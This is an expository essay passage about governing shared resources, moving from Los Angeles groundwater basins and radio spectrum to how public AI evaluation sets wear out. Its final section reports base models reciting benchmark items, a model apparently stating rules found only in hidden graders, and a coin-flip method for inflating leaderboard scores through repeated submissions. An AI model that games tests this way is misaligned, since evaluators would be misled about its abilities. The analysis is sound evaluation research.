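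California law made the race worse. Owners of land above a basin had first claim to the water they used on that land. Cities and water companies that piped water to customers elsewhere, known as appropriators, could take only the surplus. But an appropriator who openly took non-surplus water for five years gained a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody could tell whether there was a surplus, because nobody knew a basin's safe yield or how much the others pumped. A landowner could therefore sue too early, paying the legal costs and winning nothing, or too late, after already losing the right. Lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their pumping later.

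The Raymond Basin lies under Pasadena and several neighbouring cities. From 1913, its users pumped more than the safe yield. Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 users combined, so it had the most to lose. Between 1914 and 1923 it channelled floodwater onto gravel beds to refill the basin, which also benefited the other users, who paid nothing. In the 1930s it tried to arrange a voluntary cut. When that failed, it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other users in 1937.

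The court asked a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, to survey the basin. The survey took until 1943 and cost about $53,000, and it gave all the users the same figures to argue from for the first time. The agency found that they were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin with a safe yield of 21,900, so they had to cut their pumping by about a quarter.

They still had to decide who would pump less. In Ostrom's simplified version of the bargaining, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, appropriators pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. The appropriators would keep only 10,000 if the judge ruled entirely for the landowners, and the landowners would keep only 4,000 if he ruled entirely for the appropriators. Equal percentage cuts would leave the landowners with 8,800 and the appropriators with 13,200. Each group would lose 27% for certain, but would avoid a long and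 expensive trial in which the landowners risked losing 67% and the appropriators 44%.

One lawyer represented 16 of the 32 parties, which helped, and within six months all but two had signed an agreement based on equal percentage cuts. In December 1944 the judge made it binding on all parties, including a water company that never signed, and the California Supreme Court upheld the decision. Each user received a fixed share of the safe yield, which they could lease or sell. These shares were in effect individual transferable quotas, some three decades before Christy proposed them for fish. The court also appointed a watermaster, an official who measures what everyone pumps, and the users paid two thirds of the cost.

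### West Basin and the replenishment levy

West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. It had about 500 parties and none was dominant, although 19 pumped about 85% of the water. When coastal wells turned salty in the early 1940s, many owners inland considered it a local problem. A survey in 1944 found no natural barrier anywhere that would stop the sea. The main users then formed an association, which paid for technical studies and sent members a weekly newsletter. Three of these users started a lawsuit in 1945.

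This time the official survey almost ended the negotiations. It put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year, but users were pumping 90,000 by 1952. Cutting pumping by two thirds would have left cities short of water, and even the users who wanted limits opposed it. Engineers on the negotiating committee estimated that everyone could manage a cut of 25% to 30%. The committee drafted an agreement based on that estimate. It would take effect only once holders of 80% of the rights had signed, so nobody had to cut alone. The agreement reached that threshold in November 1954.

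The city of Hawthorne refused to sign. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than the agreement would have allowed. The extra pumping saved the city at least $100,000 and lowered the water level for its neighbours. The final judgment in 1961 also applied to Hawthorne, but it came 16 years after the lawsuit began. The judgment set total rights at 64,065 acre-feet, more than twice the safe yield.

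The users made up the difference by adding water. In 1959 voters created a replenishment district for West Basin and the larger Central Basin next to it, with the power to charge for every acre-foot pumped. Planners expected to need about $6 per acre-foot. The district spends the money on imported water and treated wastewater. It injects some of this water through a line of wells along the coast, forming an underground ridge of fresh water that holds back the sea, and lets some soak into gravel beds inland. The charge discourages pumping and pays to replace the water. A charge on companies that hire expert testers could similarly pay to train more testers.

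Water users in Central Basin had watched West Basin go through the same process. Before anyone sued, they paid a private firm to study their basin. They agreed to cut pumping by 20% and had a court-approved interim agreement ten months after the lawsuit began. The process cost them about $450,000, compared with about $3 million in West Basin.

Each year the watermaster publishes how much every user pumped. Early on, the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years. The watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to this, and the company soon complied. Ostrom reports very few violations by the original parties over a combined 107 years of operation across the three basins, although newcomers who pumped without buying rights sometimes ended up in court. In 1985 monitoring cost $2.40 per acre-foot of rights in West Basin, less than 2% of the cost of pumping the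 water.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom drew her list of principles from mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of them centuries old. She then checked it against cases that included these basins.

| Principle | In the Los Angeles basins |
|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and to who may use it | Surveys mapped each basin, and the judgments listed the users |
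| Rules that suit local conditions and link what users take to what they contribute | Each basin had its own cut, and users pay the levy on every acre-foot |
| Most people affected can take part in changing the rules | Pumpers negotiated the cuts themselves |
| Monitors answer to the users | Users can ask the court to replace the watermaster |
| Penalties start small and grow | Publicity came before legal action |
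| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Associations met regularly, and the courts kept the cases open |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | State law let users create their own districts |
| Large systems have several layers | Associations, districts, the county and the state each had a part |

Ostrom compared 14 institutions or groups of institutions. The six she rated robust met every design principle that applied to them, and no failure met more than three. This evidence is limited because she drew the principles from five of the six robust entries, and she herself judged both which principles each entry met and how well it had done. She called the list of principles speculative. The Los Angeles basins are a better test because they appear in the comparison twice. Before the lawsuits they met two of the principles and were failing, and afterwards they met all eight.

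One of the failures Elinor Ostrom studied was in the Mojave Desert, near Los Angeles. In 1966 a single regional agency asked a court to settle water rights across an area with 15 groundwater basins, some connected and some independent. The agency treated them all as one basin and negotiated mainly with the biggest pumpers, while a state report denied that two of the large sub-basins were overdrawn. After recall elections and years of dispute, the agency suspended the case in 1974. The users were subject to the same California law as those in Los Angeles, but they hadn't agreed on the state of the water supply and had no association through which to do so. A body that tried to cap developers' use of annotators before anyone had counted the annotators would face a similar problem.

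Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to classify AI institutions, and interprets monitoring as the ability to audit the origins of data, the behaviour of models and the use of computing and energy. None of these audits would show how many hours of annotation or expert testing a developer had bought, which a watermaster for those inputs would have to measure.

### Measured effects of rights, fees and limits

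The Mojave users eventually reached a settlement after a new lawsuit in 1990, and the court approved it in 1996. It gave users tradable pumping rights in proportion to what they had pumped between 1986 and 1990, and gradually reduced the total. The settlement covers only part of the aquifer, and landowners just beyond its boundary can still pump freely. *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?* (Ayres, Meng and Plantinga, 2019) compares land values on either side of that boundary. The boundary follows old survey lines and the surface drainage of a river, so there is little reason for underground conditions to change there. A sudden jump in land values at the boundary would therefore suggest that the rights were worth having.

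The study compared 3,060 parcels outside the towns and within about three kilometres of the boundary. Land inside was worth 219% more, or about $26,500 per parcel. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 918%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. There was also some sign of a jump at the boundary in the late 1970s, when no settlement existed, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That jump may reflect landowners' expectations of a future settlement, or some difference unrelated to water. Subtracting it leaves roughly a doubling in land values, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

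Most of the gain was in the south, where farmers can sell water rights to growing towns. The estimate for the north was small and could easily be zero. Ayres and colleagues put the total benefit at $422 million to $481 million, of which $350 million went to farmland. Setting up the system cost $40 million. These figures leave out any benefit from a higher water level, since the level is the same on both sides of the boundary. The water table dropped 30 feet between 1964 and 1990, then began to stabilise. Well drilling increased just outside the boundary once the limits took effect, which suggests that some of the water saved inside it went to people who had not cut their pumping.

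The study didn't examine how the gains were shared, as the researchers acknowledge in UC Santa Barbara's *A System for Success*. Pumping rights, like fishing quotas, went to existing users in proportion to past use, which rewarded those who had pumped most.

Farmers in Colorado's San Luis Valley instead chose to charge themselves a fee for pumping. *Responding to a Groundwater Crisis* (Smith, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in pumping among farmers who paid the fee with the change over the same years among farmers who didn't, and found that the fee cut groundwater use by 33%. According to CU Boulder (2017), farmers switched to crops that need less water and irrigated more efficiently. The method removes fixed differences between the two groups, but farmers who adopt a fee may already have been planning to pump less.

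Payne Institute's *Economic Incentives and Conservation* (2018) reports that the fee strengthened norms in favour of conservation. Economists sometimes worry that a price will instead weaken people's sense of duty, since anyone who pays may feel entitled to pump. Engineering reports described in Chicago Policy Review's *The Conservation Effects of a Variable Tax on Groundwater Withdrawal* suggest that the aquifer may be stabilising, but don't show that it has started to refill.

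In the Sheridan 6 district in north-western Kansas, irrigators asked the state to enforce a limit on water use. From 2013, each could apply up to 55 inches of water per acre over five years, using more in dry years and less in wet ones. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), also using difference-in-differences, estimated that water use fell by about 26%. Most of the reduction came from putting less water on the same crops rather than from taking land out of irrigation. The limit and the fee had effects of similar size, and in both places the farmers themselves had asked for action.

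### The case that management gains little

In 1980 the economist Micha Gisser and the mathematician David Sánchez compared unregulated pumping with the best possible plan for the Pecos Basin in New Mexico and found that the plan did hardly any better. Their result has troubled groundwater economists ever since, because it suggests that the costs of lawsuits, meters and watermasters could easily exceed the benefits.

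The invented basin shows why they could be right. If the same ten farms sat above an aquifer that stored ten times as much water, an extra acre-foot would lower the level by only a ten-thousandth of a foot. The total damage would fall from $40 to $4, and the ideal fee from $36 to $3.60, too little to change behavior much. In the long run, users also can't pump more than nature puts back, whether or not pumping is regulated. In the model that Ayres and colleagues use, pumpers end up taking the same amount each year either way, and regulation only keeps the water level higher.

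Several replies concern what the calculation leaves out. Gisser and Sánchez assumed that every well lowers the water equally for everyone. The level actually drops most around the well itself, so close neighbours can suffer far more than the average suggests. Their comparison also left out compacted ground and salt water. In West Basin the main threat was losing the reservoir altogether, which would matter far more than a few dollars' difference in pumping costs.

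Gisser and Sánchez asked how quickly irrigators should draw a basin down. Much of the benefit that Ayres and colleagues measured in the Mojave seems to come instead from moving water from farms to towns that would pay more for it, which a market can do even if it barely changes the water level. They roughly calculate that at most 39% of the benefit comes from trade, but the margin of error is so wide that this hardly narrows the range of plausible shares.

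The original argument still holds for a large aquifer far from the sea, where all the users grow similar crops. It applies equally to AI inputs. If the pool of annotators is very large compared with the number developers hire, one developer's hiring will barely raise costs for the others, and a cap would mostly add paperwork.

### California's groundwater act

The Los Angeles approach spread slowly. Ayres and colleagues count 26 Californian basins with well-defined pumping rights. Of these, 19 have measured quantities and allow trading, and they represent 4% of the state's aquifers. In 2014, during a severe drought, the state passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, which requires local agencies in overused basins to write plans and carry them out. The most overdrawn basins have until 2040 to stop the damage, and most others have until 2042. Under the act, damage includes falling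 water levels, sinking land and salt intrusion.

Agencies can choose their own methods, including meters, fees, limits and markets. UC Santa Barbara says a market run by the Fox Canyon agency in Ventura County is widely regarded as the first under the act. It also reports that pumpers in the Borrego sub-basin, near San Diego, agreed in early 2021 on a system that includes a market. Most of the larger cuts are still to come. In East Turlock, in the Central Valley, the local agency beat its 2025 target but faces a 40% cut over the following 16 years, according to Save US Farms' *East Turlock Farmers Are Cutting Groundwater Use Under SGMA* (2026).

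If a local plan is inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation. Pumpers then have to report their use to the state and pay it fees, and the board can eventually impose its own plan. The board first used this power in April 2024, on the Tulare Lake sub-basin, and put the neighbouring Tule sub-basin on probation that September. The threat works much as the court did in Raymond Basin, since users who can't agree on a cut may have one imposed on them. But the Kings County Farm Bureau has sued, arguing that the board exceeded its authority. Solis (2026), in *Kings County judge considering whether to advance groundwater lawsuit*, reported in June 2026 that a judge was still deciding whether the case could proceed.

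## Spectrum: limiting interference in a resource that is never used up

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. Unlike a fishery or an aquifer, it has no stock to run down. A band that people have used for eighty years works as well as an untouched one, and leaving it idle adds no capacity. But two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, and a receiver may be unable to make out either signal. This congestion ends as soon as one of them stops transmitting, whereas an aquifer can stay low for decades after pumping stops.

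### What an interferer costs

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much data a noisy channel can carry without errors. Engineers often extend the formula to treat other people's signals as extra noise:

C = B log₂(1 + S/(N + I))

C is the capacity in bits per second and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range in hertz. S is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is the background noise and I is the interference.

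A user alone on a 20 MHz channel, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, can send 20 × log₂(101), or about 133 megabits per second (Mbit/s). If a neighbour's signal arrives equally strong, the ratio of signal to noise plus interference drops from 100 to just under 1, and capacity drops to about 20 Mbit/s. Once the neighbour stops, capacity returns to 133 Mbit/s, however long the interference lasted.

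| Users of the channel | Average for each (Mbit/s) | All together (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 133 | 133 |
| Two at once | 20 | 40 |
| Two taking turns | 67 | 133 |
| Ten at once | 3 | 30 |
| Ten taking turns | 13 | 133 |

A cap on total use would not by itself prevent interference. Suppose a regulator let each of two stations transmit for only half the hours in a year. If both chose the same hours, each would average 10 Mbit/s over the year, half of what they had without the cap. If they chose opposite hours, each would average 67 Mbit/s with the same airtime. In a fishery, by contrast, boats that take turns but land the same tonnage leave roughly the same stock behind. A cap on the total is therefore suited to preventing depletion, but congestion requires a schedule and technical standards that keep users from interfering with each other. Evaluators who share one rate-limited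 connection to a model, for example, need a timetable more than a quota.

Transmission power is the most important setting to standardise, because each user gains by raising it. If one of the two stations doubles its power, its capacity rises from 20 to 32 Mbit/s and its neighbour's falls to 12. If the neighbour then doubles its power too, both return to about 20 Mbit/s but use twice the electricity.

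Low power also lets people use the same frequency in many places. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the signal from an interferer ten times further away arrives a hundred times weaker. In the example it would be as strong as the noise, and capacity would be 113 Mbit/s instead of 133. A hundred such interferers transmitting at once would reduce capacity as much as the nearby one, so small contributions can add up here too, but the harm ends when the transmissions stop.

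Some of the scarcity comes from law. *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Westling, 2026) lists legal rights to transmit among the causes of scarcity, along with bandwidth, interference and network design. A regulator can therefore create a shortage by keeping a little-used band closed.

### Exclusive licences and auctions

An exclusive licence lets only one holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area, within set technical limits. The holder then schedules the transmissions. A mobile network, for instance, assigns each phone times and frequencies for sending. The holder usually has to pay for the licence and build a network by a deadline.

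For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum in the United States, gave licences away after comparing applicants at hearings. The Supreme Court had accepted the case for government control in 1943, reasoning that only so many stations can operate without interfering with one another. The economist Ronald Coase replied in 1959 that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that prices ration them. In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase suggests that prices are especially helpful when users as varied as police forces, taxi firms, oil companies and film crews might all want the same frequency.

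*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) sets out Coase's argument, which separates what a licence permits from who gets it. Once the regulator has defined the rights, it can sell them to the highest bidder. Holders can then bargain over interference. Two might share a frequency by agreeing on hours, power or location, or one might buy the other out. Some interference can be worth allowing, because preventing it also has a cost, and a station may reasonably accept it if its neighbour pays enough.

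Regulators and industry experts ridiculed the proposal. New Zealand held the first auctions in 1989, and the FCC followed in July 1994, selling ten paging licences for $617 million. By the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. Hazlett and colleagues call the auctions a textbook success and estimate, using a rule of thumb, that they avoided about $17 billion in losses to the economy. Auctions are still the FCC's usual method. One that ended in June 2026 raised $3.57 billion (SatNews, *$3.57 Billion Milestone*, 2026), and the FCC plans another for July 2027 (Winslow, *FCC Adopts Plan for C-Band Auction in July 2027*, 2026).

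Auction revenue reflects what bidders expected the licences to be worth, which may not be what they turned out to be worth. The paging licences never proved profitable, because mobile phones were about to replace pagers. An auction also doesn't settle how much spectrum is for sale. Hazlett and colleagues complain that US regulators have released too little for mobile networks and that auctions may make this artificial scarcity worse.

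### Unlicensed bands

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use bands where anyone with approved equipment may transmit without a licence or a fee, but users get no protection from interference. Power limits keep most signals within a home or an office. Wi-Fi devices also listen before they transmit. If the channel is busy, a device waits until it is quiet and then for a short random time, so that two waiting devices seldom start together. If it receives no acknowledgement, it tries again after a random wait drawn from a longer range. European rules require devices to check for other signals in the main 5 GHz Wi-Fi bands, and the Wi-Fi standard includes this check everywhere.

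Listening before transmitting fails when two devices are out of range of each other but within range of the same receiver. It also doesn't guarantee anyone a particular speed, and connections in a crowded block of flats can be slow all evening. No rule limits the number of devices or the amount of data they send, which in a fishery would be open access. The lack of limits is tolerable here because the harm stays local and ends when the devices stop transmitting.

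*Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the think tank ITIF, argues that Coase was attacking government control of spectrum and that his economics also supports unlicensed use, though his admirers often oppose unlicensed bands. It would be absurd for millions of households to negotiate with their neighbours over each router. Hazlett and colleagues doubt the wider claim that smart devices have made property rights in spectrum obsolete, objecting that it compares real markets, with all their costs, to an idealised alternative.

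Unlicensed devices can also share a band with licensed users. In April 2020 the FCC opened 1,200 MHz around 6 GHz to unlicensed devices, though tens of thousands of users already operated there. *Use It or Share It* (Calabrese, 2021) explains that low-power devices may use the whole band, but only indoors, while stronger ones may use 850 MHz of it under an automated system that protects the existing users. *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Britain is trying to balance Wi-Fi and mobile networks in the upper part of the same band.

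### Three tiers at 3.5 GHz

The US Navy runs radar between 3,550 and 3,700 MHz, but not everywhere or all the time. Since 2015, FCC rules have let others share the band through the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, which has three tiers of access. Military radar comes first. Next are companies with priority licences, which 228 bidders won for a total of $4.6 billion in 2020. In the third tier, anyone with approved equipment may transmit for free wherever the higher tiers leave room, including on channels that a priority licensee isn't using.

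Private companies run the software that enforces the tiers. A radio registers its location and requests a channel. The software checks whether the radio would interfere with higher-priority users, then either grants a channel and a maximum power or refuses the request. When the Navy needs the frequencies, the software withdraws the grants of radios that might interfere.

The number of active devices grew from about 130,000 in April 2021 to 400,403 in July 2024, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's spectrum. NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) reports that 71.4% of devices then relied on the free tier alone and 94.9% used it at least in part. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) describes one coordinator's data, in which the share using the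 free tier at least in part had reached 96.3% by July 2026. In 41% of US counties, radios held grants on all 15 channels. These figures are based on permission to transmit, though, and a radio with a grant may be sending very little.

The band has also had few reported conflicts. Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* summarises a panel at which a speaker from the cable industry's trade group said that users had shared the band with the Navy without any interference. Cable companies hold priority licences, so the speaker had an interest in saying so. Bidders had been more cautious, paying 22 cents per megahertz for each person covered, compared with 73 or 74 cents in a neighbouring band. The economist Paroma Sanyal attributed the gap more to uncertainty about the rules than to sharing itself.

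The main dispute is over power limits. CTIA, the mobile carriers' lobby, points out that most outdoor radios in the band already transmit at the maximum, and argues that higher limits would cover the same areas more effectively. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band* cites its author's own technical study to argue that a proposed increase would cut data rates at some factories a thousandfold. Both claims fit the capacity formula, since more power helps whoever has it and hurts the neighbours, but the formula can't determine whose loss matters more.

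Users also depend on whoever runs the software that coordinates the band. Google will stop running its service on June 10, 2027, and its customers will have to switch to another spectrum manager. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Federated Wireless already had about 85% of the market in June 2026.

### Idle licences and hoarding

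Exclusive rights can waste spectrum in a way that they don't waste fish. If the holder of a fishing quota doesn't fish, the fish remain in the sea and may breed, whereas the capacity that a spectrum licence holder leaves unused is lost, like an annotator's idle hour.

Calabrese, who campaigns for shared access, calls most federal and commercial bands "grossly underutilized". An FCC task force made a milder finding in 2002, that many parts of the spectrum were unused for significant periods. Some of this disuse is innocent, such as when a holder is waiting for equipment or customers. But a holder may also be waiting for the price to rise or keeping the band from a rival, which regulators call warehousing.

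The usual remedy is a use-it-or-lose-it rule, under which a holder that misses its construction deadline can lose the licence. The satellite and mobile company EchoStar shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. Its licences required it to cover at least 70% or 75% of the people in each area, depending on the band, and the FCC had moved the final deadline from June 2025 to 2028, as PhoneArena's *FCC Chairman Carr uses his bully pulpit to threaten EchoStar* explains. In May 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to restore the earlier date. TV Tech's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar's 5G, Satellite Spectrum* quotes him complaining that the extension also spared the company the agreed penalties.

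SpaceX claimed that EchoStar's use of one band was less than 5% of a real network operator's, according to Fierce Network's *FCC questions EchoStar about how it's using 5G spectrum*. SpaceX had an interest in a low figure because it wanted spectrum for its own satellites.

EchoStar then sold licences to SpaceX and AT&T in deals worth over $40 billion. When the FCC (2026) approved the deals in May 2026, it described the 115 MHz involved as underused. Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reports that a federal judge later released EchoStar's subsidiary Dish from its commitment to build a nationwide network. The pressure probably moved the spectrum to companies more likely to use it, but it didn't make hoarding a bad investment. An analyst quoted in Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025) estimated that EchoStar had paid about $4.4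 billion for the licences it was selling to SpaceX for $17 billion. In the same article, Westling defends a forced sale as better than taking the licences back for a new auction, which would have been slow.

Calabrese prefers a use-it-or-share-it rule. Others may transmit on an idle licensed band until the holder is ready to start service there, and then they must leave. The holder keeps the licence, so the regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith or confiscate anything. The FCC has applied such a rule at 3.5 GHz and in a former television band at 600 MHz. The rule suits users who can move to another frequency, but it's less attractive to anyone who has to buy equipment for one band and may be told to leave. Temporary users also make investments they want to protect, and at 3.5 GHz these already make the rules harder to change.

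### Too many vetoes

Spectrum can also lie idle because too many people hold rights to it. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, the law professor Michael Heller describes how a resource goes to waste when many owners can each block the others. He calls this an anticommons, the mirror image of a commons.

Suppose a company wants to offer a service that needs permission from several licence holders, each of whom charges a fee per customer. If the fees add up to P dollars, 100 − P thousand people sign up. A single holder would charge $50, attract 50,000 customers and collect $2.5 million. With several holders, one that adds a dollar to its fee gains a dollar from every customer who stays and loses its whole fee from every customer who leaves. It stops raising its fee pᵢ when

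pᵢ = 100 − P

This has the same form as the rule for boats in the invented fishery, so with n holders the total fee is 100 × n/(n + 1). Four holders charge $20 each, or $80 in total. At that price only 20,000 people sign up, and the holders collect $1.6 million between them. Each holder ignores the customers that the others lose because of its fee. If one holder refuses, there is no service.

In the 1980s the FCC divided the United States into 734 territories for mobile phone licences, which made national service hard to establish. Heller (2010), in *Gridlock Economy*, compares this fragmentation to the medieval Rhine, where so many barons built toll castles that merchants gave up on the river. He blames fragmentation for slow American wireless networks and quotes a Motorola executive's remark that "most of the spectrum is empty most of the time".

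That evidence is mostly anecdotal. Carriers eventually assembled national networks by buying licences and each other, so dividing the spectrum seems to have caused an expensive delay rather than a permanent barrier. EchoStar's spectrum sat underused even though it had a single owner. But agreement gets harder as more people hold a veto, whether the resource is spectrum or data. If each of the thousands of people who contributed to a preference dataset could block its reuse, the dataset might go unused even though copying it costs almost nothing.

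## How a public evaluation set wears out

Contamination and adaptive reuse can both make scores on a public evaluation set poor evidence of how a model will do on questions it hasn't seen. In contamination, a model has trained on the test items and can recall answers it should have to work out. In adaptive reuse, developers see the scores and choose their next models accordingly, until the models suit the particular items in the test. This can happen even if the items stay secret. The two problems need different remedies. Limiting how often developers may submit models slows adaptive reuse, but it doesn't remove test items from a training set.

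### How test items reach the training data

Public test items can contaminate a language model's training data even if nobody cheats. Models learn from huge collections of web text, and a crawler may copy the repository that holds the test, or blog posts, course notes and worked solutions that repeat the questions. People who write practice material for a model's later training may also borrow from well-known tests. Some developers may add test items on purpose to raise their scores.

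Contamination, where test items end up in training data, has been a problem since the first large language models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites the 2020 GPT-3 paper, in which OpenAI flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks as contaminated. A developer can search its own training data for test items. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior.

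| Method | Sign of contamination | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Long word sequences from the test appear in the training data or on the web | Misses reworded copies, and the web is not the training data |
| Rewording | Accuracy falls when the wording changes | The new wording may be harder |
| Masking | The model restores a hidden part of a question | The context may give it away |
| Fresh replica | Accuracy falls on newly written items of the same kind | The new items may be harder |
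| Free continuation | The model writes out test items that nobody showed it | Finds only what the model happens to recite |

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied the first three methods to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for them. A question counted as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the text of the right answer. By this measure, 13.8% were contaminated. Search results are only a rough guide to what a developer trained on, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

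They then had GPT-4o reword about a hundred other questions. One of the two versions described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on the indirect versions. Only GPT-4o itself lost no accuracy under either kind of rewording. Perhaps its own wording suited it, or the rewritten questions were harder for the other models. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points instead of 7, although both averages come from the same answers.

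In the masking test, they hid either a wrong answer option or a long word from the question and asked the models to restore it. On average they flagged 72.5% of questions. They take this as strong evidence of memorisation because random guessing would almost never succeed, but that is the wrong comparison because language models learn by predicting missing words from context. A better baseline would be how often the same models can fill gaps in questions written after their training ended. The models restored the exact text of a wrong option in 14.2% of cases. This is stronger evidence, though some options can be inferred from the others. For example, a model that sees "true, true", "true, false" and "false, false" can work out that the missing option is "false, true".

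One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely above the 25% that guessing would give, and never restored a word or an option exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memory, but a fault in how their software read the model's answers seems more likely. The study makes a fair case that MMLU is contaminated, but its estimates of how much depend heavily on the method.

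### Models that recite the test

Stronger evidence comes from letting a model keep writing after it answers a test question. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied four base models, which have finished their main training on text but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it several solved examples and then a question. If nothing stops it after the answer, the model keeps writing questions in the same format, which it normally makes up. Qin and colleagues checked whether these questions were real items from the same test.

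An item counted as recited only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. None of this text was in the prompt, so a match is hard to explain unless the model had seen the item in training. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, along with the official solutions. It also recited 85% of a school science test and 80% of a set of mathematical word problems. In one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

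The method can give false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can predict the other. All four models therefore appeared to recite between 12% and 15% of the dataset, but Qin and colleagues do not count those matches as evidence of a leak.

They marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks to estimate how much those items had raised each score.

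| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since a model could have solved some of those items without having seen them. It may also be too lenient, because a model can learn an item without ever reciting it.

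The same public files gave two of the models scores that hardly depended on recited items and gave a third a very misleading score. Unlike overfishing, one developer's training on a test leaves other models' scores as informative about those models as before. But it hurts anyone who wants to compare the models, because someone who sees only 85 and 78 can't tell which model is better. When people post the questions in more places, later developers also suffer because their crawlers are more likely to pick up the questions.

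Hiding part of a test from the model may not be enough. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to do on a computer and grades the results with checks the model doesn't see. Qin and colleagues cite a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who found that in 23% of its attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appear only in those checks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old one.

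Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro and found signs of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact range the checks allowed for each of the four voices. The model may have guessed these ranges, since textbooks give standard ones for choral voices, but the rise between models is harder to explain by guessing.

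A developer can also fit a model to a test without ever training on its items, for example by writing practice tasks that closely resemble them. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, but one would also expect this drop if developers had kept whatever raised their scores on the original tasks.

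### How much a score can mislead

A model's true accuracy is the share of items it would get right from an endless supply of similar ones. Its score on a test differs from this by chance. On 1,000 yes/no items, a model that guesses will typically score within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%.

Among many models, some will be luckier than others. If the developers fix all k models before anyone sees a score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the damage:

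P(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 1,000 items, the error is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 9.4 for a million. For k models and n items, it grows only with √(log k / n), so one test could evaluate a huge number of models if nobody used the scores to design them.

In practice, developers do use the scores. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain what this does to the guarantee. The first score can take n + 1 values, and the developer may build a different second model for each of them. Each of those models can again receive n + 1 different scores, and so on. After k rounds there are up to (n + 1)ᵏ models that the developer might have built, and the guarantee has to cover them all. Putting (n + 1)ᵏ in place of k turns log k into k × log(n + 1),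 and the possible error becomes of the order of

√( k log(n + 1) / n )

Apart from the logarithm, this is √(k/n). By the time there have been as many submissions as items, the guarantee is worthless.

### Beating a test with coin flips

A person needs no knowledge of the subject to produce errors of this size. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack, and the version below differs slightly from it.

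Suppose the organisers of a test with 1,000 yes/no items keep the answers secret but report every submission's score. Someone fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping coins and submits them all. About half the sheets score above 500 and half below, and the average distance from 500 is about 12.6 items. The person then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, so a sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510. The 100 sheets now average about 512.6 right answers, slightly better than chance on this test.

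The sender then makes a final sheet by taking a majority vote on each item. On average, 51.3 of the 100 sheets have the right answer to a given item, with a typical spread of 5 either way. The majority is right on about 60% of the items, which is the final sheet's score. On 1,000 fresh items, the same procedure would take a majority vote of coin flips and would score 50%.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here. With reversal, and as long as k is well below n, the gain over chance is roughly

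√(k/n) / π

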